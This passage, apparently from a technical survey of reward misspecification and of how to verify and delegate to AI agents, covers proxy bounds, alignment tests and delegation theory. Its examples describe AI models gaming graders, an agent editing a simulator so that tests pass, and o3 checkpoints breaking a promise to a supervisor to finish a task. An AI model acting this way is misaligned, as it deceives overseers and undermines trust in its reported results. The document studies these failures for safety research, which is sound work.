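where both gains are relative to the base policy and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. If r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. With a divergence of 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the user gains too. With a divergence of 99, the proxy gain has to exceed about 6 standard deviations. The theorem does not cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

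The ORPO training method subtracts a penalty for this divergence from the proxy reward. The table compares this penalty with one on differences in the actions chosen in each state, which is closer to common practice in training language models. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, so higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on U |
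|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

For the language model, the two penalties are equivalent. They differ most in the glucose simulator, where the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient and the proxy mainly rewards keeping the cost of insulin low. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes each action, but it gradually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

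In the pandemic row, the penalised policy beats the base policy but falls far short of a policy trained on U. Staying close to a mediocre base policy protects the user from hacking but gives up most of the possible gain, so the theorem does not bound regret.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that ORPO's penalty strength was tuned using the true reward, which a designer would not have. They train the agent against the worst utility function that is still r-correlated with the proxy. If p is the proxy gain in standard deviations, their guaranteed gain in U is

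r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

With r = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and p = 0.8, the new bound guarantees 0.28 standard deviations, while the older one guarantees 0.25. Both bounds reach zero at p = 0.6, so the new one doesn't certify any more policies as safe. But it ranks policies by their exact worst case, which makes it a better training target.

As expected, the new method beat ORPO on worst-case reward, which it optimises. A more informative test used 1,000 possible reward functions, sampled at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Over a wide range of levels, the new policies had higher average reward and lower variance than ORPO's. Part of ORPO's weakness came from a poorly trained network for estimating the divergence, and training that network for longer improved ORPO's worst-case reward. A variant that was given the features the reward could depend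 on lost its advantage when the true reward used other features.

Liu and colleagues exclude from their worst-case figures any trajectory that reaches states and actions outside the base policy's experience, because the worst case there is unbounded. The designer also has to choose r without seeing U. In their search, Liu and colleagues settled on values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### How much a designer must specify to avoid catastrophe

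A very capable agent may find its best options well outside anything a base policy does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study such an agent, which knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume that

R ⟂ environment | U.

Once we know what the user wants, the proxy gives no further information about the world in which the agent will act. This assumption is reasonable if designers fix the reward before learning what the agent could do there. It fails if they revise the reward after watching the agent, as Marklund and colleagues suggest doing to reduce the risk.

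Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected utility of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the user. The "primordial value" is the expected utility when a fully capable agent maximises the best reward chosen with no such information. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines, so the user would prefer an agent that knows nothing to a catastrophic one. How bad a catastrophe is depends on the gap between the baselines, which they assume is large.

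In one example, an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator to make the tests still pass. Designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but they could not rule out every similar trick in advance.

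Their main theorem gives the least information about U that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D / a.

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the primordial value. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin whose probability of heads equals the threshold and one whose probability of heads equals the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The formula divides by a because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify enough of them for the agent to reach at least one.

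Suppose the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe plan needs millions or billions of them. For D to reach one terabyte in this example, the second probability must be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The probability might be that small if nearly all conceivable outcomes are worthless noise, but the theorem takes it as given.

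The theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. A second version sorts outcomes into groups of equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping doesn't help much, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. For a car, some gentle and punctual ride might be possible on half of all roads, even though any particular ride of that kind is possible on very few. The group's attainability is then 0.5, and the bound falls below 5 bits. The number of bits needed for a safe reward therefore depends heavily on how well the agent generalises from one good outcome to similar ones.

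A poor proxy can still be useful to a less capable agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy raises expected utility above the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The agent stays close to the best uninformed policies, which are harmless, and uses the proxy only to favour some over others. This works as long as some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. The recommender's results showed the same pattern, rising from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1. A designer can't learn from the theorem how much optimisation is too much, or whether the gain is worth having.

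Marklund and colleagues show that any proxy with too little information has a low expected utility, averaged over possible users and environments. Cross and colleagues give a similar warning, but they show only that at least one catastrophic proxy passes a given test. In their railway example, a controller sets two switches at a junction, which gives four possible states. It agrees with the operators about three of them but rates highest the one in which two trains crash. A test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states would pass this controller. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a single wrong rating is much harder to find.

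Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy in their continuous model is unnatural, and they expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well. They would need to know which proxies training tends to produce to say how likely a catastrophe is. The catastrophes they describe occur only as optimising power grows without limit, so they recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

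### When a wrong reward helps

Agents in training are far from unlimited optimisers, and some errors do no harm in their case. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The method repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the paper's simplest case, the push towards an output equals the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward.

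Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model initially produces the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, so its average reward is about −0.82. The push towards each output is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which is about 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16 for the mediocre output and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.002 for the best one. The model moves towards the mediocre output and stalls there, because the pushes fade once it produces almost nothing else. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the model moves directly towards the best output instead. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves grows without limit as the best output's initial probability shrinks.

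The error in this example is 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The first bound allows a loss of 3.6, which exceeds the scale's full width of 2, yet the proxy has the same best output as the true reward. A bound based only on the size of the error cannot distinguish this error from the spike that Cross and colleagues describe.

Two other kinds of error usually make little difference. One is a wrong score that is still below the model's initial average score, unless it belongs to the best output. The other is a wrong score for an output the model hardly ever produces at the start. The proof for the second kind requires a starting probability that is exponentially smaller the longer training runs, so it covers only rarer and rarer outputs as training continues. An error can also cause harm without changing which output scores highest. If a common but bad output receives a mediocre score, the model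 may get stuck producing it, and the user gets that output if training stops early.

Shang and colleagues derive these results for a simple model with a single prompt and exact gradients, then test their implications on real language models. In one experiment, each response had to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial rewards succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

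They also adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The adjusted scores usually predicted improvement better than the standard score, but their correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory is therefore more convincing as an account of which errors are harmless than as a way to predict which reward model will work best.

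### Which assumptions separate the results

These results are compatible because they assume different things about the error and about how far the agent pursues its reward.

| Result | What it assumes about the error | How far the agent optimises | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | At most ε at every x | Fully | Loses at most 2ε per decision |
| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* | Omits features that compete for resources | Fully | Can lose without limit if an omitted feature can fall far enough |
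| Laidlaw and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Correlation r under a base policy | Only near the base policy | Does no worse than the base policy if the bound is positive |
| Marklund and colleagues | Too little information about unrelated outcomes | Fully, knowing the environment | Does worse than with an uninformed agent |
| Cross and colleagues | Rare, or only in how features trade off | Without limit | May end up with a very bad state |
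| Shang and colleagues | Depends on which outputs have wrong scores | For a limited time, from a known start | May lose, gain or notice nothing |

Designers can limit the user's loss most easily when X has few enough values to check one by one. The car that counted both braking and the gap needed only four rewards. With about 100 test rides for each, every reward should be within roughly 1 point of the right value. If structural alignment holds and the car's beliefs are accurate, the passenger then loses at most about 2 points per decision, and 400 rides for each reward would halve that. A language model has far too many possible outputs to check one by one, so its designers have to limit how far its behaviour departs from what they have already seen.

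## Testing whether a finished agent meets the conditions

A passenger who buys a finished self-driving car, or a regulator who has to approve it, did not assess its reward and may not be able to read it. In 2021 Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum proposed value alignment verification, a method for testing such an agent with a few questions chosen so that an aligned agent passes and a misaligned one fails.

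They call a policy aligned if, from every state, it gives the user as much expected utility as the best possible policy would. It is approximately aligned if the shortfall never exceeds some ε. With ε = 0, this is close to functional alignment, seen from outside the agent. Nobody can check every state, so they use a short test, which assumes that the user's utility and the agent's reward are both weighted sums of the same known features and that the agent always finds the best policy for its reward.

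### From a policy to a set of inequalities

Let w be the list of the agent's weights. For each state s and action d, let μ(s, d) list the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes d and afterwards follows the user's best policy. If d\* is the user's preferred action in s, the agent also prefers it to d when

w · [μ(s, d\*) − μ(s, d)] > 0.

Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary through the origin, and keeps one half. The weights that satisfy all of them lie where these half-spaces overlap. If the agent's weights lie there, every single departure from the user's policy lowers the agent's expected reward. By a standard result about Markov decision processes, no longer series of departures can then raise it, so the user's policy is the only one the agent would choose. (This assumes that the user has a single best action in each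 state. Ties need more care.)

If "more than 0" were replaced with "at least 0", the overlap would be the set of rewards under which the user's policy is optimal. That set is too broad for a test because it includes the uninformative reward whose weights are all 0.

A grid of 100 squares with four moves in each gives 300 inequalities, but many follow from the others. A linear program can find the redundant ones, so the test can skip them.

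### A test with two questions

Suppose a passenger loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 2 for each jolt. The car's reward falls by p for each minute of delay and q for each jolt, and the tester doesn't know p or q. The car will encounter four scenes, each with a slow vehicle ahead.

| Vehicle ahead | Staying behind | Overtaking | Passenger prefers | The car agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
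| Lorry | 5 minutes | 3 jolts | Staying (−5 against −6) | 3q > 5p |
| Tractor | 10 minutes | 4 jolts | Overtaking (−8 against −10) | 10p > 4q |
| Bus | 3 minutes | 3 jolts | Staying (−3 against −6) | 3q > 3p |
| Road sweeper | 20 minutes | 2 jolts | Overtaking (−4 against −20) | 20p > 2q |

In the lorry scene, q must be more than about 1.67 times p, and in the tractor scene it must be less than 2.5 times p. Both inequalities can hold only if p is positive. When they do, the conditions for the bus and road sweeper scenes hold too, so only these two inequalities need to be checked.

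If the tester can read the weights, they don't need to test-drive the car. A car with p = 3 and q = 7 passes, since 21 is more than 15 and 30 is more than 28. A car with p = q = 1 fails the lorry scene. If the car only reports rewards, the tester can ask for its reward for a ride with one minute of delay and no jolts, which is −p, and for a ride with one jolt and no delay, which is −q. If the car only ranks pairs of rides, the tester can give it the lorry and tractor scenes unchanged.

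### When the agent reveals only its actions

Often the tester can only put the car in a situation and watch what it does. In the four scenes above, this works almost as well, because each choice shows which side of a boundary the weights lie on. On a longer drive, the car chooses the best action given what it will do next, which may differ from what the user would do, so agreement in the tested states no longer proves that the inequalities hold. A car can also pass by luck. One that chose at random would pass the lorry and tractor test a quarter of the time.

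The choice of scenes also affects the test's errors. Brown and colleagues considered both the scenes that define the boundaries and those where a wrong choice is worst for the user. In the example, the worst mistakes are with the road sweeper (a loss of 16 points) and the bus (3 points). A car passes those two scenes whenever q is between 1 and 10 times p. If the mixture of the two weights is equally likely to lie at any angle between "only delay matters" and "only jolts matter", about 44% of cars pass but only 10% agree with the passenger in all four scenes. More than three quarters of the passes are therefore false, which makes this a poor test of exact alignment. It is a reasonable test of approximate alignment, because a car that passes falsely can choose wrongly only with the lorry or the tractor, where the passenger loses at most 2 points.

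Brown and colleagues tried heuristic and approximate tests in a wide range of grid worlds and in simulated driving. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch, repeated the grid-world experiments, and extended them to more actions and to rewards that are not linear in the features. They report high accuracy, with low rates of false passes and false failures, from a minimal number of questions. These results are good evidence that the procedure works where its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence that it would work for a car on a real road, where the tester has to guess the features.

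Brown and colleagues also considered users who cannot state their weights. The tester can ask such a user to compare pairs of rides and then check whether the agent makes the same choices. But if the user answers wrongly 5% of the time, a perfectly aligned car matches all 20 answers only 36% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 17 raises that to 98%, but it also passes about 29% of cars that agree with the user's true preferences on only four comparisons in five, assuming that the errors are independent. Asking more questions makes it less likely that an aligned car fails or a misaligned one passes, but takes more of the user's time.

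### Roads and features outside the test

The car with p = 3 and q = 7 passed, but its weights are not a multiple of the passenger's. If following a convoy would add 11 minutes and overtaking it would add 5 jolts, the passenger would rather overtake, for a loss of 10 instead of 11. The car scores overtaking at −35 and following at −33, so it stays behind.

A tester who can design the scenes can do better. Suppose overtaking always adds 10 jolts, and the car stays behind when the delay is 19 minutes but overtakes when it is 21. Then q is between 1.9 and 2.1 times p, and on any road the passenger loses at most 0.1 points from a wrong choice for each jolt by which the options differ. Brown and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments.

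*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), however, objects that the method cannot verify performance in novel situations. Its example is a car that learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. The learned reward might favour stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All four fit the recorded drives, but only the last two favour stopping for a dog that runs out alone. The objection is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the tester knows which features count, and here the tester doesn't know whether "dog" is one of them.

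Mahmud and colleagues suggest asking the agent to explain its reward. For example, a self-driving car in a familiar scene with a person and a dog reports its reward and how much each feature contributed. If the dog contributed almost nothing, the tester can see the problem without having to test the car on a stray dog. The agent then offers a second explanation, based on another reward function that fits the data. The tester picks the better explanation, and the agent discards the reward functions that would have explained the scene differently. The method finds and repairs errors, and Mahmud and colleagues demonstrate it in five domains.

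The test requires an agent that can expose its reward and a tester who can recognise a good explanation. Explanations based on a single scene can also mislead. If the intended reward is "stop for pedestrians or dogs", the car should still stop when the dog is removed from a scene that also contains a person. An explanation based on removing one feature at a time would therefore assign the dog no importance, just as it would for a car that ignores dogs.

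An agent is even harder to test when its reward depends on something the tester never thought of. Suppose the car also earns a bonus for passing its operator's charging stations, and none of the test scenes has one nearby. The car satisfies every inequality about delay and jolts, and more questions about delay and jolts would not expose the bonus. The check on paths in an influence diagram catches such faults when designers know what the reward depends on, but a tester who sees only the agent's behaviour has no such diagram.

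### Agents whose objective nobody wrote down

A trained language model has no reward weights to read. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores its outputs. The finished model may have learned to do what its users want or what it predicts a grader would reward. The two kinds of model behave identically in situations where graders reward what users want, so tests drawn from those situations can't distinguish them.

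*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how models behave when their beliefs about their grader are changed. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour responds to those beliefs. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

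That example was hand-picked, and putting the grader's wishes in the prompt is unreliable because capable models often recognise the conflict as a test and do what they think the tester wants. The model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that in evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of runs, then, they took such actions without reasoning openly about graders.

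### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues gave the model each belief by training it further on about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Another language model wrote these documents as if the belief were true. They describe what someone prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

Changing one belief is not enough. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to it. Every model in the main experiment therefore learned two opposing preferences:

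1. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f, and that the users prefer the opposite.
2. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses f.
4. The gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The styles were neutral choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues pitted the grader against the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. They also compared these three with one another.

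They applied this to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved from early to late in a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run against all three opponents, while the gaps between the other pairs changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but mixed on moral dilemmas and on longer exercises in which the model acts as an agent.

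Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the results, including longer reasoning and later checkpoints absorbing documents better, and found none that accounted for them. Better absorption could produce a rise, but it should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

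| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion did not make it dishonest. When it believed instead that the grader rewards honesty, that belief made it keep its word, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

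To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training rather than the measurement, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. More independent support comes from two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Training to cheat raised the average gap on one style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also judged Kimi K2.5 the weaker cheat.

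### Whether choices depend on the user's utility

The claim that a model acts on its user's utility and not on the grader's score can be written as another conditional independence condition:

choice ⟂ grader's wishes | U.

Once we know what the user wants, learning what the grader rewards should not improve our predictions of what the model will do. A positive gap is strong evidence that the late o3 checkpoint fails this condition on these tasks, but a gap of zero would not be evidence that it meets the condition.

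To see why, suppose the log-odds of using style f rise by g if the grader favours it and fall by g if the grader opposes it, and that the users' wishes shift them by d in the same way. The first copy's log-odds then shift by g − d and the second's by d − g, so the gap between them is 2(g − d). The condition requires g = 0, but a model with g = 2 and d = 2 breaks it and still has a gap of zero. Models with g = 3 and d = 1, or g = 2 and d = 0, both have a gap of 4, although only the first responds to its users' wishes. Separating g from d would take two more copies, one that believes the grader and the users both favour f and one that believes they both oppose it.

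The honesty result is also less directly related to U than it may look, because that test set the grader against the company that built the model. The style tests set the grader against users in general rather than the person making the request.

Højmark and colleagues list other limits. Their evidence of a trend comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that might change the result. They had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so on an unfamiliar model a small gap might mean only that the model didn't adopt the beliefs. They doubt that the method will keep working on models that can detect that someone has altered their beliefs. So far they have run the main checks themselves, but they have published the documents, so other researchers can repeat the test on open models.

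Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a broader criticism of the search for reward-seeking. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, but similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might please graders only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count this as reward-seeking because the two motives look the same while a grader is watching, although they could lead to different behavior when no grader is watching.

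A test also loses value when developers train against it. Suppose 20% of candidate models are aligned, and that aligned models pass a test 95% of the time and misaligned ones 10%. A model that passes at the first attempt is aligned with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. If developers retrain every failure until it passes, and the retraining teaches models only to pass the test, every model passes but still only 20% are aligned. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to respond to such training by updating their beliefs about what earns reward, without changing their aim.

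Evidence from inside the model can help because it doesn't depend on the model's choices. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it.

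Even a sound result describes the model only at the time of the test. Arike, Donoway and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent working unsupervised for long periods may gradually depart from its assigned goal, and that the early changes in its behaviour may be subtle.

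## Deciding whether to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent

An agent that fails some of these tests may still be worth using. People pay financial advisers fees they would rather keep, and consult doctors who spend less time on them than they would like, because these experts know more than they do. Herrmann and colleagues treat the choice to delegate as a decision problem. The user weighs the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values, and its reach (the problems and options open to it). The user may be unsure about all three, and delegates if doing so has a higher expected utility than deciding alone. This reverses the off-switch game, in which the agent chose whether to defer to the user.

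### Total trust in an agent with the same values

Suppose first that the agent has the user's utility function and faces the same decisions, so only their beliefs differ. The user totally trusts the agent if

E_user[X | E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In other words, a user who learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t will then expect X to be at least t as well. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proved that a user wants to delegate every possible decision exactly when they totally trust the agent. Wanting to delegate a decision means expecting the agent's choice to be worth at least as much as any option the user could pick alone.

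Trust is necessary because if it fails on some quantity, there is a decision the user would rather keep. Suppose a car estimates that a short cut will save either 10 minutes or 2. Its passenger thinks the higher estimate is too optimistic, and on hearing it would expect to save only 6 minutes. If another road is certain to save 8 minutes, the car will take the short cut whenever its estimate is 10. The passenger expects to lose 2 minutes each time, and so would rather insist on the other road. The converse, that trust fails on some quantity whenever there is a decision the user would rather keep, is harder to prove.

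Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, a and b. The first option yields 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the second yields the reverse. Either option has an expected value of 0 for a user who chooses alone. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to a when a is true and 0.9 to b when b is true.

| True state | Agent's score, first option | Agent's score, second option | Agent's choice | User's payoff |
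|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | First | 1 |
| b | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Second | 1 |

Delegating is worth 1, although the agent is never certain which state it is in. In a contrasting example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent gives the true state a probability of only 0.2, so it picks the wrong option in both states and delegating is worth −1.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a user totally trusts an agent exactly when the user expects the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure, meaning every measure that rewards people for reporting what they really believe. They also construct an agent that the user expects to have a lower squared error on every proposition, but whom the user does not totally trust. A good score on one measure of accuracy therefore doesn't justify delegating everything, even to an agent with the right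 values.

### Why differing values rule out unlimited delegation

The condition for delegating every decision is much stricter when the agent's values may also differ from the user's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the user wants to delegate every decision if and only if the agent shares every preference for one action over another that the user would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. It follows that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the informed user must think it at least as likely.

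For any disagreement between the agent and the user, the proof constructs a decision that the user would do worse by delegating. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a car is of a hurried type, which changes lanes behind a slow lorry. As before, the passenger's utility is 76 for slowing down and 72 for changing lanes. The car must choose between two options that have the same result unless it is hurried, in which case one leads to slowing down and the other to changing lanes. The options differ only when the car would choose wrongly, so good decisions by other types of car cannot make up for the error. Delegating this choice therefore lowers the passenger's expected utility by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. This loss is small, but a user can be willing to delegate every decision only if none of them has an expected loss.

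The theorem assumes that the user might face such tailor-made decisions, that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the agent might break a tie either way. The agent in the two-state example doesn't know its own beliefs, because otherwise it could work out from its 0.8 that the state was a. The theorem requires only near-perfect agreement, since the agent must rank actions as the informed user would but can score them differently.

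*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites a related result from economics about human agents, Dessein's 2002 finding that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, the principal in such models knows the agent's bias, whereas the user of an AI system seldom does.

### Delegating a narrower set of decisions

A user who delegates only some decisions can accept more disagreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the user and the agent share the same values but disagree about the chance of rain. The user thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent's probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. The user considers the agent far too cautious, and would be sure of rain after learning that its probability is 0.6 and sure of no rain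 after learning that it is 0.4.

| Cost of the bet | User decides alone | Agent decides | User hears the agent's probability, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Letting the agent decide is never worse for the user than deciding alone, whatever the bet costs. But the agent and the informed user would still disagree about some bets. For example, if the bet costs 0.9 and the agent's probability is 0.6, the agent refuses it, though the informed user would take it.

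This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the disagreement would matter for a different bet, one that costs 0.9 and that the bookmaker cancels if the agent's probability is 0.4. A user deciding alone would accept that bet and expect to gain 0.05, but the agent would refuse it. A user who will face only plain bets on rain doesn't need to worry about this. Differences in values can be harmless for the same reason. The car with a hidden bonus for passing its operator's charging stations is safe to use on roads without those stations.

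The last column of the table shows that advice can be worth more than delegation. The blog post *local trust* makes this point about experts on a single subject. Someone may prefer a forecaster's probabilities to their own and do better still by combining the two. A user with time to hear the agent's estimate and act on it should therefore do that instead of delegating.

### Scoring an agent on the problems it will face

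Most users expect some kinds of problem more than others, and care about the average result. Herrmann and colleagues score an agent on a known distribution of gambles, each of which it can accept or refuse. Refusing always yields 0. The agent's expected loss is the sum of the sizes of the losing gambles it accepts and the winning gambles it refuses, each weighted by its probability. If the user and the agent face the same gambles, the user should delegate when the agent's expected loss is smaller than the user's. Comparing their average payoffs gives the same answer. When the user has no record of the agent's choices, the bounds on the harm from a poor proxy could help estimate the agent's loss.

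In one example, Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob has better information because he first learns one amount that the box does not contain. But unlike Alice, he values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size, so −$400 is worth −20 to him and $25 is worth 5.

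1. If Bob learns that the box does not contain −$400, he opens it, as Alice would.
2. If he learns that it does not contain $25, the remaining values average (−20 + 10 + 15)/3, or about 1.7, so he opens it. Alice would not, since the average in dollars is −$25.
3. If he rules out $100 or $225, the average is zero or negative, and he leaves the box shut.

Over the 12 equally likely combinations of what the box contains and what Bob learns, delegating reduces Alice's expected loss from $87.50 to $64.60, an average gain of $22.90. An agent with the same information who shared her values would have gained her $29.20, which is the value of Bob's information. His misalignment therefore costs her about $6.30.

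Bob opens a box that Alice would leave shut because his utility function shrinks the large loss as well as the large gains, though Herrmann and colleagues attribute the benefit of delegating to his risk aversion. They also conclude that Alice should still delegate if Bob charges $50. But by their table of outcomes, which applies the fee only when Bob opens the box, she would lose about $2 on average, so she should keep the decision. Delegating would be worth a flat fee of up to $22.90.

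In a second example, better information does not make up for the misalignment. The box contains −$5, $3 or $8, and Bob again rules out one amount. With equal probability, he also receives a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 for opening the box.

| Contents of the box | Alice alone | Bob's information, Alice's values | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$400, $25, $100 or $225 | $0 | $29.20 | $22.90 |
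| −$5, $3 or $8 | $2.00 | $2.33 | $1.92 |

Here the information is worth only $0.33 and the misalignment costs about $0.42, so Alice should decide for herself. Better information adds little because she already does well by opening every box.

### When wider reach helps and when it harms

So far, Alice and Bob have faced the same boxes, but an agent may also encounter problems that its user never would. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can reach three kinds of box, worth an average of $0.67 to her. Bob shares her values and beliefs but can reach two more kinds, both of which always pay. If all five are equally common, his average is $1.90, so Alice should delegate even if he charges her a dollar. A user should delegate even to an agent that tries to minimise their payoff, as long as the worst option it can reach is better than the user's best.

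Giving a useful agent more options can also make it harmful. Suppose Bob, with the square-root values of the first example, can also use Alice's money for a trade that loses $900 one time in four and gains $144 otherwise. The trade loses $117 on average, so Alice would refuse it. Bob scores it at 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 12 = 1.5 and accepts. If half of Bob's opportunities are trades like this and half are the original boxes, Alice's average falls from a gain of $22.90 to a loss of about $47, even though Bob's values and his skill with the boxes haven't changed. Alice should stop delegating once such trades make up more than about 16% of his opportunities, unless she can forbid them.

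For cases like these, where the two parties face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues propose a net score, the expected loss minus the expected gain from winning gambles accepted. A lower score is meant to be better, but this rule can be wrong because it penalises the agent for missing opportunities the user never had. Suppose a user alone always gets a sure gain of 1, while an agent always finds a gain of 10 but takes it only half the time, so the user would get 5 on average by delegating. The net score is 0 − 1 = −1 for the user and 5 − 5 = 0 for the agent, so the rule wrongly favours not delegating. Comparing average payoffs avoids this problem.

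### A shopping agent with a deal on the side

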